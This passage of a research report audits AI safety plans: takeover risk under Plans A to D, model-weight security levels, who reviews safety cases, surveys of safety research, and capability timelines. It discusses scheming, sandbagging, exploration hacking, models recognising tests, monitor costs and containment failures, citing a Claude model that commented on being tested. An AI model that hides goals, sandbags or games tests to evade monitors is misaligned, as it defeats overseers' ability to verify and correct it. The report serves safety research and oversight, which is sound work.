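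| B | The US government, which tries to lengthen its country's lead, perhaps by sabotaging rivals | Less than in A, more than in C | Confidence that rivals are being careful too |
| C | The leading company, with little help from government | 1 to 12 months | Projects that take years, and the option of waiting for strong evidence |
| D | About ten people inside each company | Almost none | The pause, and any safeguard that costs much |

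AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed version of Plan A, written as a scenario and offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the two governments reach an agreement by 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the agreement as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the deal is meant to let both countries take the time they need to become confident in their systems, without fearing that the other will cut corners.

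When there is less time, slow projects are dropped first. One is whole brain emulation, which means copying human minds into software so that people could oversee AI systems as fast as those systems run. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of notes by Greenblatt and a colleague, gives a very uncertain estimate that this would take three to five years of massive effort once AI was powerful enough to help. They consider it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C. Under Plan D the company does not pause at all, so its safety staff need methods cheap enough for reluctant managers to approve. *Ten people on the inside* gives this as an important reason for Redwood's research on control. But even control measures can cost too much. OpenAI's monitoring added 20 percent to the computing cost of the models it covered, and ten people without much influence might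 not get approval for that.

Under Plan C, the leading company has a lead of only a few months. It keeps improving its AI until the AI could take over both AI research and safety work if it were aligned. The company then pauses development and spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy, saving the rest for the AI to use after it takes over the work. The company waits this long to pause because a more capable AI does more safety work per month. If one model triples the pace of safety work and a later one multiplies it by ten, a six-month pause yields 18 months' worth of work with the first and 60 with the second. But waiting also raises the risk of losing control of the AI before the pause.

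Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, and has since concluded that the difference is smaller. In the roadmap, he and his colleague call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, which is supposed to be safer than Plan D. These are personal judgements, and the ranking of the plans is more credible than the percentages. An auditor therefore has to assess a safety technique together with the circumstances in which a company would use it. For example, debating an agent's every action is a reasonable safeguard under Plan A but would probably take more resources than a company could spare under Plan D.

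### Security

RAND, an American research organisation, introduced five security levels for AI models in 2024. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises each level by the attackers it can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
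| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

The security level a plan needs depends on what a thief would gain. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level, lists a company close to automating AI research as a primary use case. By that test, Google DeepMind's plan for AGI needs SL5, and so does the debate sketch, because its agent is somewhat better than people at AI research. A developer whose model is too weak to help a novice hacker needs much less security.

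Theft undermines almost every other link, because a safety case describes one system in one setting. A thief can run the model without monitors, access limits or a team that responds to alerts, and can train it further until little of the original safety training remains. The developer's evidence may all be correct but no longer apply to the stolen copy. Theft also leaves the developer less time, since a rival that steals the model has caught up. However, Greenblatt and his colleague point out that if poor security means China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, American companies that slow down also slow China, and so lose little of their lead.

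SL5 is meant to withstand the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues propose cutting the company's research network off from all outside networks. Inside it, the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) would sit in enclaves that run only tested and signed code. A physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave would hold even if every other defence failed. If the weights fill two terabytes, stealing them would take about half an hour at a gigabyte a second, but more than six years at 10 kilobytes a second.

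The companies are some way from this. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Their draft covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. The chips on sale in early 2026 fell short, partly because their makers did not design them to resist physical attack. Companies may also need government help to vet staff well enough. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse it. Anthropic says it has built prototypes of extreme security measures, but prototypes do not protect the models a company uses every day.

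This level of security would also interfere with other links. Interpretability researchers need direct access to the weights, so they would have to work inside the enclaves and get their code tested and signed first. A sealed network would rule out OpenAI's internal deployment, in which employees can give a model access to the internet and Slack. Outside reviewers would need vetting before they could work unescorted in the enclaves. A company that plans its security and its safety research separately may be unable to deliver both on the schedule it promised.

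### Time

A company can choose to delay its own model, but it loses money by doing so. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* explains that a developer earns back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If that period lasts six months, a four-week delay uses up about 15 percent of it. The loss would be smaller if a rule delayed every competitor by the same four weeks, which is one reason a company might support a required delay that it would not choose on its own.

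OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that a leading developer can stop. In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. That is over a third of a one-month lead but only 3 percent of a 12-month lead, so under Plan C the sacrifice could be serious or minor. OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed, and its engineers could see what to repair. But a company that stopped because it had no guarantee against exploration hacking would not know whether the wait would last months or decades. No developer is publicly known to have paused for that kind of reason, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to do so even if its competitors did not.

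In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and wrote that it should put meeting "certain safety bars" ahead of speed. He also called on governments to establish shared bars, which means that for now OpenAI sets its own bars and decides whether it has met them.

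A government could delay every developer under its jurisdiction, and two governments could do most of what Plan A requires. Political support for this is weak. The head of CeSIA counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. That number has been doubling roughly every five and a half months, but discussing the risk commits members to much less than voting for a costly treaty would.

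### Who reviews a safety case

A reviewer can affect a decision only if they have enough access to find problems and some way to make the company respond. The arrangements that companies have tried or proposed differ mostly in how much power they give reviewers to make the company respond.

| Reviewer | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's senior staff, under its guidelines | Everything about a training run | Each can veto the run |
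| METR, on Anthropic's August Risk Report | The internal version of the report | Criticism only; Anthropic could have vetoed publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people inside the company for four months | Can publish unfavourable findings but has no veto |
| A government evaluator, as OpenAI proposes | A mandatory evaluation before release | Cannot block the release |
| The government, as Anthropic proposes | Tests in the style of aviation regulation | Can block or reverse the release |

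Apollo's staff are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and see much of what its employees see. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. They can notice things that a company would leave out of a report, such as an alert that nobody followed up. But their access depends on the company's goodwill, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. OpenAI says that outside assessors' work helps inform its deployment decisions, so their findings are advisory.

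OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes to strengthen CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the main federal body for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews the proposal provision by provision and finds that a developer may release its model if CAISI misses a deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. The proposal also relies on private assessors, an industry that barely exists. Government staff might be quicker and more independent, since there are about five frontier companies to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic published its stricter proposal eight days later. Both schemes act before release, which is too late for incidents like OpenAI's in July and September.

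Current and upcoming rules are weaker than Anthropic's proposal. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Illinois will require audits from 2028. California's legislature passed two bills on the supply of reviewers. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. OpenAI endorsed both bills in September, according to Lehane, though it would prefer federal rules.

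Legal power would not resolve scientific disagreements about safety. An auditor can establish that a company kept its records and ran the tests it promised, but experts disagree about whether those tests show that a model is not scheming. A company can contest a refusal that rests on one side of that dispute. Better evidence on the research links would make it easier for a reviewer to refuse approval and for a developer to earn it.

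### Can companies make a high-assurance case?

Greenblatt argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to make what he called high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short. He had in mind AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all work a person can do remotely, and he assumed that a company builds it within four years. The argument has six premises:

1. A high-assurance case must show that a company poses very little existential risk, perhaps less than 0.25 percent over its whole life. It has to cover theft and a seizure of power by insiders as well as misalignment.
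2. This takes at least SL5 security, which no company is likely to reach in four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.
3. It also takes strong evidence against scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that the evidence would turn out favourable enough to bring his estimate of scheming down to about 3 percent.
4. Something else, such as control, must then reduce the risk about twelvefold. He gave a 40 percent chance that even a tenfold reduction through control would be infeasible at a bearable cost.
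5. Earlier AI systems could speed up the work, adding about six years of progress on optimistic assumptions. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need high-assurance cases of their own.
6. A company that could not make the case would carry on, because a pause would last for years and end its position as a frontier developer.

He put the chance of success below 20 percent. The first premise is demanding. By his own figures, even if the evidence on scheming is favourable and control reduces the risk tenfold, the risk is still 0.3 percent, before counting theft or a power grab. The third premise is the easiest to dispute because, unlike the second and sixth, it depends on how likely scheming seemed before anyone looked for evidence. Greenblatt acknowledged that people with different starting points would reach very different estimates.

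The events of 2026 bear on only parts of the argument, because the AI it concerns does not exist yet. The task force's target date for being able to reach SL5 falls around the end of his four years. Anthropic's new policy and how short OpenAI's halts were are what he would have expected given the sixth premise. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses an agent, which is more than he might have predicted, though these cases lack the rigour he had in mind.

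He seems to have overstated one worry, that bad results from the tests people were building for safety cases would not change what anyone did. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad results in internal tests. Cancelling one release is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing for several years, so this does little to refute the sixth premise, but it shows that a test can affect a decision without being part of a high-assurance case.

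That is also the main reply to Greenblatt. A monitor that stops half of all sabotage attempts removes a large part of the risk, even though the result is not high assurance. Greenblatt accepts some of this. He thought a case for keeping risk below 5 percent would be more achievable, though it would probably still need SL5, and would have benefits similar to those of ordinary risk analysis. He preferred to call it risk analysis if the company was going to proceed anyway. The name matters because "safety case" suggests that the system has been shown to be safe. A company that goes ahead at 5 percent should say so and list the links it could not support.

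### Dependencies in the audit

A maturity level would be misleading for links like these, because a company can have excellent public evidence that a security measure works and never install it. The audit should instead record who must act, the date by which they must start, and what research would make the action easier. For example, if a plan needs SL5 at the end of 2028 and a secure facility takes two years to build, the company has to start by the end of 2026.

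| Dependency | Who must act | By when | Research that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 security | Developers, chip makers and builders of datacentres; perhaps government, for vetting staff | Now, for 2028 or 2029; chip makers while they are still designing the chip | Chips that protect a model from their own host computer; ways to detect poisoned training data |
| A pause by the leading company | Its executives and board | Before its AI can take over AI research | Tests that recognise this level of capability; cheaper safeguards, in case the pause is short |
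| A US–China agreement | Both governments | 2029, in *AI 2040* | Ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets |
| A reviewer who can refuse | Congress or state legislatures | Before the training run that the review is meant to cover | Agreed standards for evidence about alignment |
| No training against the alarms | The developer | Every training run | Automatic checks on what the reward depends on |

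Research on verification could matter most for Plan A, since neither government will want to slow down if the other can cheat. Greenblatt and his colleague suggest having an AI inspect a company or country and report only whether it is complying, so that the inspection reveals nothing else. AI could also help search for secret projects and design chips that enforce an agreement. Researchers can test many of these methods today by having one team hide a violation and another look for it.

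An agreement that governs large datacentres also assumes that dangerous AI needs them. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* expected someone to discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commented that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. The scenario includes measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but verification becomes harder each time researchers find one. The audit entry for the agreement should therefore state how much computing power the inspectors expect a violator to need, and someone should check that figure regularly.

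## Which links recur across the plans and how much research stands behind them

Every developer needs security, time and institutions in much the same way, but the plans differ more in the research they depend on. The table gives the levels from the six audits. "No" means the argument does not use the link. "Unscored" means the argument uses the link but the audit gave it no level, usually because the link needs engineering more than new knowledge.

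| Link type | AISI's debate sketch | Google DeepMind's plan | Anthropic's sketches | OpenAI's guidelines | Cyber template | Scheming template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing work people cannot judge | Debate: 2 to 3 | Amplified oversight: 3, mixed | No | Graders that catch cheating: 4, mixed | No | No |
| Generalisation from training to deployment | Constant retraining: 2 | Robust training: 4, unfavourable | Deception would show up in training: 1 | Alignment tests: 4, mixed | No | No |
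| Detecting hidden goals | Exploration hacking only: 2 | Alignment tests: 4, mixed; certification: 2 | Red and blue teams: 4, mixed | Alignment tests: 4, mixed | No | Hidden abilities: 2 |
| Monitoring | Oracle only, unscored | 4, catch rates not given | 4, mixed | Familiar misbehaviour: 4; unfamiliar: 2 | After release: 2 | If inability fails, unscored |
| Containment | Sealed datacentre, unscored | Access limits, unscored | Limits, with monitoring: 4, mixed | Sandboxes, unscored | Withdrawing the model: 2 | If inability fails, unscored |
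| Validity of tests | Tests of the simulated judge: 2 | Alignment tests: 4, mixed | Convincing the model that a test is real: 3 | Alignment tests: 4, mixed | Test tasks: 4, mixed; sandbagging: 2 | Recognised tests: 4, unfavourable; sandbagging: 2 |
| Safe use of AI for alignment research | Sabotage threat model: 2 | Long-term strategy, unscored | AI as grader or monitor: 1 to 4 | Tracing a faulty model's work, unscored | No | Example only, unscored |

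The validity of tests is the only row in which all six plans have a scored link. Each plan relies at some point on a test as a proxy for something the developer cannot observe, such as how the model will behave in use or what it could do if it tried. A developer that stops trusting debate can rely more on monitoring, and one whose model becomes too capable for an inability argument can turn to control. But none of the plans offers an alternative for a developer that cannot trust its tests, and relying on monitoring still requires testing the monitors.

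OpenAI's alignment tests appear in three rows because the plan depends on them to find faults the model conceals, give results that hold when the model recognises a test, and predict what the model will do with more access. A single failure in these tests would weaken three parts of the plan.

The plans differ most on whether the developer has to produce an aligned model. The arguments in AISI's and Google DeepMind's plans start with training, so they need good feedback on work that people cannot judge. Anthropic's sketches and the two templates do not need such feedback. OpenAI's plan is in between, because it needs graders that do not reward cheating but relies for now on containment and monitoring.

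Google DeepMind's long-term strategy depends on AI systems that help align their successors, but the audit of its plan found no separate link for showing that this help is honest. In the last row, only AISI's sketch and Anthropic's incentives sketch address this directly.

### Four inventories of the field

A field inventory starts from the research instead of a plan, so it can find work that an auditor would not think to look for. Four recent inventories used different methods of counting or ranking.

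Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and put each paper in the one category that fitted best. They found 80 papers:

- 31 on improving human feedback
- 19 on interpretability
- 10 on robustness
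- 9 on safety evaluations
- 3 each on power-seeking and honesty
- 2 each on unlearning and systems that are safe by design
- 1 on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them
- none on controlling untrusted models or on the safety of several AI systems interacting

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the whole field for the year to 30 November 2025. The team gathered more than 3,000 papers and posts, filtered them with language models and then by hand, and kept 700 to 800. It sorted these into agendas (lines of work that share a method, an aim or a group of leading researchers) and spent only about two hours on each agenda. The online database, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, also names funders and estimates full-time staff for many agendas. A paper can appear under several agendas, so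 adding up the paper counts for each agenda overstates the total.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety team also guessed which core problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. Its *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 29 agendas under goals that generalise wrongly, 26 under a superintelligence that fools its human supervisors, 13 under one that hacks software supervisors and 8 under an AI that escapes its containment.

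*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers which research areas should take priority. Of the 515 people invited to rate up to 105 areas, 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements: that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage (importance), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability). The ranking multiplies the two average scores.

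Few people rated each area, and 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. The top area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, received three importance ratings, all 5. If one of them had been a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. The researchers mostly invited people who had published on the areas, and respondents chose which areas to rate, so many probably rated their own field.

*The Singapore Consensus* lists priorities but gives no counts. The first edition (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew on research agendas from AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so where it agrees with their plans, it is not independent support for them. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It adds a fourth area, society's ability to cope with failures, to the original three of assessing risk, developing safe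 systems and controlling them. Its new priorities include tests that still work when a model can recognise them, and ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

### Where the research is

No inventory uses the plans' links as categories, so the table shows the closest category for each link. The brackets give the Shallow Review's paper count, then its staff estimate.

| Link type | Closest agendas in the Shallow Review | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 | Closest survey area (importance, tractability) |
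|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing work people cannot judge | Debate (6; no estimate), weak-to-strong generalisation (4; 2–20), asymptotic guarantees (4; 5–10) | 31 on all kinds of human feedback | Debate (4.1, 3.5) |
| Generalisation from training to deployment | Emergent misalignment (17; 10–50), safety of reinforcement learning (11; 20–70) | 10 on robustness | Adversarial training (3.8, 3.6) |
| Detecting hidden goals | Sparse coding (44; 50–100), reverse engineering (33; 100–200), lie detectors (11; 10–50) | 19 on interpretability, 1 on model organisms | Eliciting latent knowledge (4.25, 3.25) |
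| Monitoring | Control (22; 5–50), monitoring of written reasoning (17; 10–100) | None on control | Monitoring of AI agents (4.67, 4.22) |
| Containment | Self-replication tests (3; 10–20) | Outside the study's scope | Isolated computing environments (4.57, 3.43) |
| Validity of tests | Situational awareness (11; 30–70), sandbagging (9; 10–50) | 9 on all safety evaluations | Finding latent abilities (4.38, 4.25) |
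| Safe use of AI for alignment research | Supervising AIs that improve AIs (8; 1–10) | No category | Too few ratings |

The sources agree more on monitoring than on any other link. All six plans include it, though AISI's sketch applies it only to the oracle and the scheming template uses it only as a fallback. Survey respondents ranked monitoring AI agents fourth among the 76 areas with enough ratings, and their scores for it varied little. Research on control has also grown since 2022–24, when the three companies published nothing on it. The Shallow Review lists 22 papers, though these come from the whole field and not just those companies. Arb Research lists one recent Anthropic paper that tests both sabotage by AI agents and the monitoring meant to catch it.

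Detecting hidden goals has the most papers, mainly because of interpretability. Sparse coding, which includes the sparse autoencoders in Anthropic's sketch, has 44 papers, more than any other agenda outside red-teaming. But respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues ranked analyzing features and circuits 60th, with strong disagreement, and ranked validating and applying interpretability methods 13th. Only seven or eight people rated each area, but the gap in rankings fits Google DeepMind's decision to move from cataloguing concepts to practical tasks.

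Generalisation has 29 agendas, the most of any core problem, but the link has no favourable result in any column. This is partly because the count covers agendas that would help if they succeeded, and partly because some of the work documents failures. Studies of emergent misalignment, for example, show that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. These findings are a good reason to doubt that training generalises as intended, but a plan also needs a method that makes it do so.

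The clearest shortage is of research on how to use AI safely for alignment research. The agenda closest to this topic has eight papers and between one and ten staff. Another agenda, on using existing models to align later ones, lists 12 papers and posts, but judging by their titles, only three are about AI systems that do alignment research, and one of those is AISI's debate sketch. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight.

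The theory behind the debate sketch also has few people working on it. Even before Irving and Pfau left, work on asymptotic guarantees had only four papers, an estimated five to ten staff and one listed funder, AISI. No agenda is dedicated to exploration hacking, the main concern in the sketch.

The low count for containment, by contrast, is a poor measure of how much work exists, because Arb Research left out secure datacentres and automated cybersecurity, and Delaney and colleagues left out methods to prevent model theft. The survey did include security, and its widest gap between importance and tractability was for access control, which respondents rated 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. They evidently thought this kind of work needs more than $10 million and two years.

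### Many tests, few reasons to believe them

The validity of tests shows how a busy field can leave a link uncovered. Each plan that tests a model's choices needs some version of the claim that a model which behaves well in a test would behave well in the same situation outside it. Research would have to do three things to support this:

1. Measure how often the model recognises a test, including when it writes nothing about it.
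2. Find out how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.
3. Design tests whose results hold anyway.

The Shallow Review lists 183 papers and posts under its evaluation agendas, counting repeats. The largest agendas are red-teaming, with 57, and general capability tests, with 34. The agendas on situational awareness and sandbagging are closest to the claim and together have 20, or 11 percent. The others mostly cover what models can do, or what researchers can get them to do.

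A good result on a new test supports the claim only if the model did not recognise the test. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misbehaviour. If the model recognised none of them, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in less than about 0.3 percent of such situations. If the model recognised 900 and was careful in all of those, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3 percent.

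If researchers publish ten times as many scenarios but the next model recognises 99 percent of them, again only 100 count. The limit is still about 3 percent, so the developer knows no more than before.

Bengio and colleagues cite Apollo Research's tests of a Claude 4.6 model. The model's outputs included remarks about being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of alignment.

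The other 163 entries are still useful because a bad result can reveal a fault, as when a model misbehaves even though it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after results of this kind. Red-teaming is also directly relevant to other links, such as safeguards against misuse. These tests can refute a claim that a model is safe, but the plans also need evidence that supports the claim.

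Even the 20 closest entries mostly contribute to the first two steps. For the third, Bengio and colleagues suggest removing cues that reveal a test, watching for suspicious behaviour during the test and making evaluations harder to game. Anthropic has also attempted this step by adjusting a model's activations. This link is among the least secure, though a ranking based only on the number of evaluation papers would probably put it near the top of the table.

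The survey gives a similar impression, since six of its ten highest-ranked areas are about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Respondents saw part of the problem, ranking the area that includes sandbagging sixth, but they ranked making evaluations more robust 25th. The sandbagging area also drew 16 ratings, more than any other.

### How unpublished work distorts the counts

Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on safeguards can help attackers defeat them, and that a method which makes a model safer may also make it more useful, in which case publishing it would help competitors. Publication could also affect national security, and sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper.

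These reasons do not affect every field equally. Interpretability is relatively safe to publish, while some work on resisting attacks is not. Paper counts therefore make interpretability look larger than it is compared with safeguards. The Shallow Review's own figures show how large the distortion may be:

| Agenda | Papers | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Safeguards that run alongside a model | 6 | More than 100 |
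| Iterative alignment (adjusting models through training on their outputs) | 18 | More than 500 |

On these rough estimates, sparse coding researchers publish at least 12 times as many papers per person as iterative alignment researchers. An auditor who saw only the papers would think sparse coding was the larger effort.

Delaney and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking which research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected companies to have little reason to do more on model organisms, multi-agent safety or systems that are safe by design. This now looks too pessimistic for model organisms, because Anthropic has since tested lie-detection methods on a varied set of dishonest models.

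Outsiders cannot easily replace the missing work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that independent research on deployed systems probably requires legal protection for researchers who access them. Without it, such research would have to rely on partnerships with the companies.

Published work is hard to count too. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, but OpenAI puts much of its public safety research in the system cards that accompany its models. The first version of the study also left out relevant papers because of faults in the code. Arthur Conmy, who works at Google DeepMind, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, that even the corrected data missed about half of the company's interpretability work from the period. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has errors too. One group commented that three of its entries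 had correct web addresses but invented titles, and that a listed critique of the group's work did not exist.

The categories do not match either. The 31 company papers on human feedback include ordinary methods for making chatbots helpful as well as debate, so that count does not measure how much work there was on judging superhuman research. Growth in the counts also does not measure growth in the field. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety included about 300 items in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but its *Methodology* puts the field's growth at only about 20 percent a year and says that the team searched harder.

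Paper counts also don't reflect what each paper found or how much it contributed. Google DeepMind's report that sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks adds one to the count for interpretability, as would a proof that they work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem on prover-estimator debate also counts as one paper, though it was the largest single advance on the debate sketch.

Unpublished results would probably change some rows of the cross-plan table more than others. Google DeepMind has unreleased debate experiments, and OpenAI must know more about its monitors' detection rates than it has published, so the levels or results for oversight and monitoring could be better or worse than they look. Hidden progress seems less likely on the theory behind the debate sketch, because AISI was its only listed funder and publishes its work. An auditor could ask each company whether it has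 unpublished evidence that would change the level or result for any link. Evaluators inside each company could check the answers without revealing the research.

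## Whether the research will be ready when the plans need it

The maturity levels describe the evidence that existed in late 2026, but a plan needs each method later, when a model reaches the capability that makes the link necessary. Developers may have enough time to improve a link at level 2 if that model is ten years away, but even a link at level 4 may not be ready in time if the model arrives next spring and they still have to fix the faults that the tests found.

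### The slack of a link

A link's slack is the date the capability arrives minus the date the link is ready. If the slack is negative, the developer must wait or go ahead without the link. A link is ready once researchers have developed the method, someone has validated it at the level of capability where the plan needs it, and developers have put it into use. The last step is easy to overlook, as when OpenAI left its misalignment monitors switched off in July 2026.

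Suppose a plan needs a way to catch sabotaged research once models can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. METR measures this capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. Going from a 16-hour horizon to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). That is 13.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 if it doubles every seven. If the method needs ten months of research, six of validation and four of adoption, it will be ready in 20 months. That is about four months before models reach the 167-hour horizon at the slower pace, and six and a half months after they reach it at the faster one.

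AI being able to complete month-long tasks is a sensible trigger for this link. Megan Kinniment of METR told IEEE Spectrum that the main consequence she and her colleagues think about is AI speeding up AI research, after which capabilities could develop very quickly.

The starting point is even less certain than the pace. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and recent models solve some of the hardest tasks METR has. METR therefore treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than the whole distance in the earlier example.

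| Horizon today | Doublings to 167 hours | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 | Slack if the method takes 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 20 | 35 | 0 to +15 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 15 | 27 | −5 to +7 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 | 24 | −6.5 to +4 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 | 9 | −15 to −11 |

An audit should report the whole range rather than a single date, because the measurement can't show whether this method will be more than a year early or more than a year late.

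### Benchmarks, real research and a faster trend

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on them greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him on the level. The company estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
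|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure, the 50 percent horizon in October was close to three hours. From there, month-long tasks would be 5.8 doublings away, which would take 23 months at the faster pace and 41 at the slower.

Naam also argues that real horizons grow much more slowly than the forecasts predict, but OpenAI's figures support this less clearly. The agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks half as long in March. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, the length of task the agents could handle at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's comparison uses an 80 percent success rate and starts in June, so both findings could be correct. Which success rate matters depends on the link. A 50 percent success rate is too low for a company to hand its research over to a model,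 but high enough to make a model that attempts sabotage dangerous.

The pace may be changing too. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking at unpublished data. In November it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that figure. It also warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than METR would like.

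Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier acceleration in April 2024, when the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise about 90 percent faster. An auditor who had used the trend from before then would have set every capability date too late. In the worked example, doubling the slower pace would bring month-long tasks forward from 24 months away to 12, turning four months of slack into a shortfall of eight.

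### What perplexity measures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The essay proposed tracking capability in a different way and setting a limit based on that measure.

A language model's first and longest stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that the developers have held back from training. To calculate the log-perplexity, also called the loss, they take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in that text, average the results and reverse the sign. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 at a log-perplexity of 0.76.

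OpenAI's held-back text comes from its own codebase. Pachocki gives these approximate values:

| Log-perplexity | What appeared at this level |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 and productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | A stream of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
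| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown; he expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki stresses that nobody predicted these abilities from the numbers. He expects evaluation awareness to increase in the last window and the main current methods of alignment auditing to become less reliable. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as he believes it has begun to do in mathematics.

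The published values allow a rough estimate of when that window will arrive. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the recent rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to the window in roughly five to six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

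Much therefore depends on why the line bent. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and then used spare computing power. If so, part of the drop was a one-time catch-up, and five to six months is too short. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have affected the older values.

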